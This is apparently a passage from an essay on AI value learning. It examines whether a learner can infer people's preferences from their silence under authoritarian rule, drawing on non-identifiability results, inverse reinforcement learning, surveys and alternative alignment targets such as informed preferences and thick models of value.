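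More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already assumes the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, does not help either. Two of the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour are that they want nothing and act by rote, and that they want exactly whatever they do. Someone who competently pursues a goal also behaves just like someone who has the opposite goal and always acts against it, and these two explanations are about equally simple.

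Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as rational, which it can't get from observation. One such assumption is that people in a safe and secret ballot usually vote for the outcome they prefer. This is hard to doubt in practice, and people rely on similar assumptions every day to judge what others want. The theorem is therefore no reason to give up on learning values. But two observers who disagree about how much fear drives a population's behavior can both explain its acquiescence perfectly, and watching the population for longer won't settle their disagreement.

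Some uncertainty about what people value remains, though less, even when the learner has a correct model of how they decide. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), different reward functions can produce identical behaviour, so the learner needs further assumptions to choose between them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in a fixed environment, behaviour does not constrain the rewards of situations that never occur. A contested national election in a one-party state is such a situation.

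### Choices made under other conditions

A learner can infer much more from behaviour in places and times where people had different options. In the invented example, seeing one person take the bargain when liberty is safely on offer multiplies the odds on prosperity-lovers by about 7.4. When liberty is unavailable, the learner must see about 930 quiet citizens to move the odds as far. A learner that has the right list of options for each setting will therefore give free choices more weight without a special rule.

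East Germany's 1990 election and Hong Kong users' posts from before the national security law are evidence of this kind. Differences between people can also help. Liu and colleagues describe a method for inferring a constraint from several agents who pursue different goals under the same rule. If monks, factory owners and students all avoid founding political parties, a ban is a more likely explanation than a distaste they all happen to share.

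This remedy is limited because free choices are rare and atypical. Migrants differ from the people who stay behind. Constraints also tend to lift when a government is failing and has no prosperity to offer, as in Poland in 1989. People's preferences may also have changed since the years when they acquiesced.

Robots can sometimes create the variation they need in their training data. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), the learner picks the starting points and goals whose demonstrations would reveal the most about an unknown constraint. With a population that doesn't protest, the most informative experiment might be to see who would protest with police waiting, and no developer should arrange that.

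Asking people to compare options is a safer way to learn their values than inferring them from coerced behavior. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons narrow down a person's reward function further than demonstrations do, except in degenerate cases where both carry the same information. One reason is that a comparison can include things the person would never do. Researchers can likewise ask survey respondents about a free election that nobody has been able to vote in, as Adserà and colleagues did in Chinese cities.

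The proof assumes that people answer according to their real values, so they need to be able to answer safely. An AI company could collect answers without names or accounts, keep no record of who said what, or use a list experiment. But anonymous answers are harder to check, list experiments need very large samples, and people who have lived under surveillance may not believe any promise from a chatbot. People also give up nothing when they answer a hypothetical question, so their answers may not match their real choices.

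Lying out of fear also differs from the kind of lying for which voting theorists have remedies. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe someone who thinks an AI's answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two other raters to give it 6. By reporting 0 instead of 3, this person can lower the average from 5 to 4. If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 6 either way. But a frightened rater lies to stay safe, whatever the effect on the result. If six raters in ten give a loyal answer 10 out of 10 because they are afraid, the median is 10.

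### Staying uncertain

When the learner can observe neither free choices nor safe answers, it should barely change its estimate of how people value control. This is hard even when the learner is given the true options, because the Boltzmann formula assigns some probability to people protesting by mistake. The absence of such protests among 1,000 quiet citizens is enough to produce odds of 8.5 to 1 that they are prosperity-lovers.

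Allowing for the possibility of those mistakes limits the damage. Suppose the learner assigns a 50% chance to fear being stronger than the formula assumes, so that liberty-lovers protest no more often than prosperity-lovers do. The same 1,000 quiet citizens then give odds of only about 1.8 to 1 in favor of prosperity. Observing more quiet citizens can never raise the odds above 2 to 1, because of the 50% chance that quiet means nothing. If the learner is 90% sure that quiet means nothing, the odds can never exceed about 1.1 to 1.

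A learner may have to act while it is still uncertain what people want. If a country is equally likely to prefer the bargain or liberty, imposing either one gives people an outcome worth 2 on average, while letting them choose, where that is possible, gives them their favourite, worth 3. This is an argument for keeping options open under uncertainty. It is weaker for a whole political system than for a personal decision, because a country can have only one government at a time and the losing side has to live with the result. Some people may also dislike having to choose.

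### Aiming at something other than preferences

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that preferences are the wrong thing for an AI system to follow, however well it infers them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares six possible targets: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. He objects to revealed preferences partly because they adapt to what people can have, so a system that followed them could act on "heavily compromised" data.

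A system built for one of Gabriel's other targets would treat a quiet population differently. If it followed informed preferences, it would estimate what people would want if they were rational and had the facts. For citizens of a censored country, this means estimating their views after years of uncensored news, and Chen and Yang's experiment provides only limited evidence of those. Gabriel points out that such a system has to apply a "corrective lens" to people's actual preferences, so it no longer relies on observation alone.

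A system that served people's interests would look at their health, safety, education and autonomy, and could largely ignore whether they protest. It would give a government full credit for lifting people out of poverty. But somebody would have to decide how much autonomy is worth, which people's acquiescence was supposed to show. Gabriel prefers values, meaning principles about what an AI ought to do that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. In practice, developers would have to consult people's beliefs about right and wrong, and censorship and schooling may have shaped those beliefs as much as they shaped people's preferences.

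Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and argue that a single score often can't represent what people value, since some values may have no common measure. If so, some people who stay quiet have no exchange rate between liberty and prosperity. They may be unable to rank the two, or may settle on a ranking only when they have to choose. A learner designed to always infer an exchange rate will attribute one to these people anyway.

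Their alternative is to hold each AI system to standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and to have everyone affected negotiate those standards. Such an assistant would have no reason to treat public quiet as an instruction to help keep people quiet. But people too frightened to criticise their government are in a poor position to negotiate with it, or with a company that needs its permission to operate. Any agreement they reached would need the same scrutiny as the authoritarian bargain.

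Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want AI systems to record why people choose as well as what they choose. They point out that someone who puts a career before relationships looks the same whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. Their "thick models of value" would separate lasting values from pressure, habit and addiction. An AI system using these models would try to learn whether a citizen is quiet out of pride in the country, gratitude for a better flat or fear for a child's job. That is the right question, but people who hide their opinions usually hide their reasons too. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

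*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats preferences as something that interaction, including interaction with AI, keeps changing. It describes four layers of preference: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. A citizen's silence may reflect an immediate wish to be safe and reveal little about the deeper layers. Staying silent may also change those layers, because people often come to value what they have already chosen. A chatbot that learned to avoid politics because its users did could speed up that change.

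Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to judge an AI system by how it changes people's preferences over time. They would accept only changes that people endorse on reflection, that rest on good information and that don't result from manipulation. This would rule out a system that taught people to be satisfied with whatever they were allowed to have. But Kanwal and Tran also note that asking people about their preferences can alter them. A survey about free elections, for example, might create some of the demand it records.

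Researchers were slow to apply these criticisms in their everyday work. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024. Most of the papers did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in for them.

### The power to correct people

Most of these remedies let somebody decide that people don't mean what they say or do. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind people's answers correspond to anything real, whether correcting the answers might remove valuable information, and whether someone could abuse this power to discard inconvenient feedback.

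A value learner that adjusts for coercion can be abused. A developer might decide that Chinese raters who praise the Communist Party are afraid, and count their praise as criticism. A government could use the same software to decide that dissidents have fallen for foreign propaganda and really want order. Both would claim to have found what people truly want, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone could not prove either wrong.

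If a rater may be afraid, the learner has reason to treat their praise as weak evidence of support, but not as evidence of opposition. Discounting the praise is safer than reversing it because the learner stays uncertain instead of becoming confident in a view that nobody expressed. Discounting can still do harm, since a group whose answers are given no weight has no influence on what the system learns.

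Developers can make abuse harder by basing each correction on measured evidence, such as a gap between direct and anonymous answers that does not also appear with a placebo list. They can also apply the same test in every country and publish the uncorrected results. Conitzer and colleagues propose modeling preferences with the rater's characteristics taken into account, then combining the ratings in a separate, explicit step. This would at least show how much weight each group received, although recording raters' characteristics could also help a government identify them.

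A learner can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss sincere support because it comes from an autocracy. Suppose that 95% of a government's supporters tell a pollster that they approve of it, and so do 60% of its opponents, because they are nervous. If supporters and opponents are equally common, someone who expresses approval has a 61% chance of being a supporter. In a country where only 10% of opponents would say they approve, the chance is 90%. Approval is weaker evidence of support in the first country, but it still raises the probability from 50% to 61%, and a learner that ignored it would lose that information.

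How much to discount a person's apparent support depends on the risk that person faced, which varies within a country. A factory worker who praises the new railway to friends, when saying nothing would have been just as safe, gives better evidence than an official who praises it at a Party meeting. In 2011, Chinese censors left up most of the harsh criticism that internet users posted about local officials, so users' praise of those officials was probably better evidence of their views than their silence about one-party rule.

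A learner that excluded everyone living under an autocracy would also have to substitute other people's values for theirs. Replacing the urban Chinese answers in Adserà and colleagues' 2026 survey with American ones would more than quadruple the value placed on free elections, and the only justification would be that Americans were free to say what they thought.
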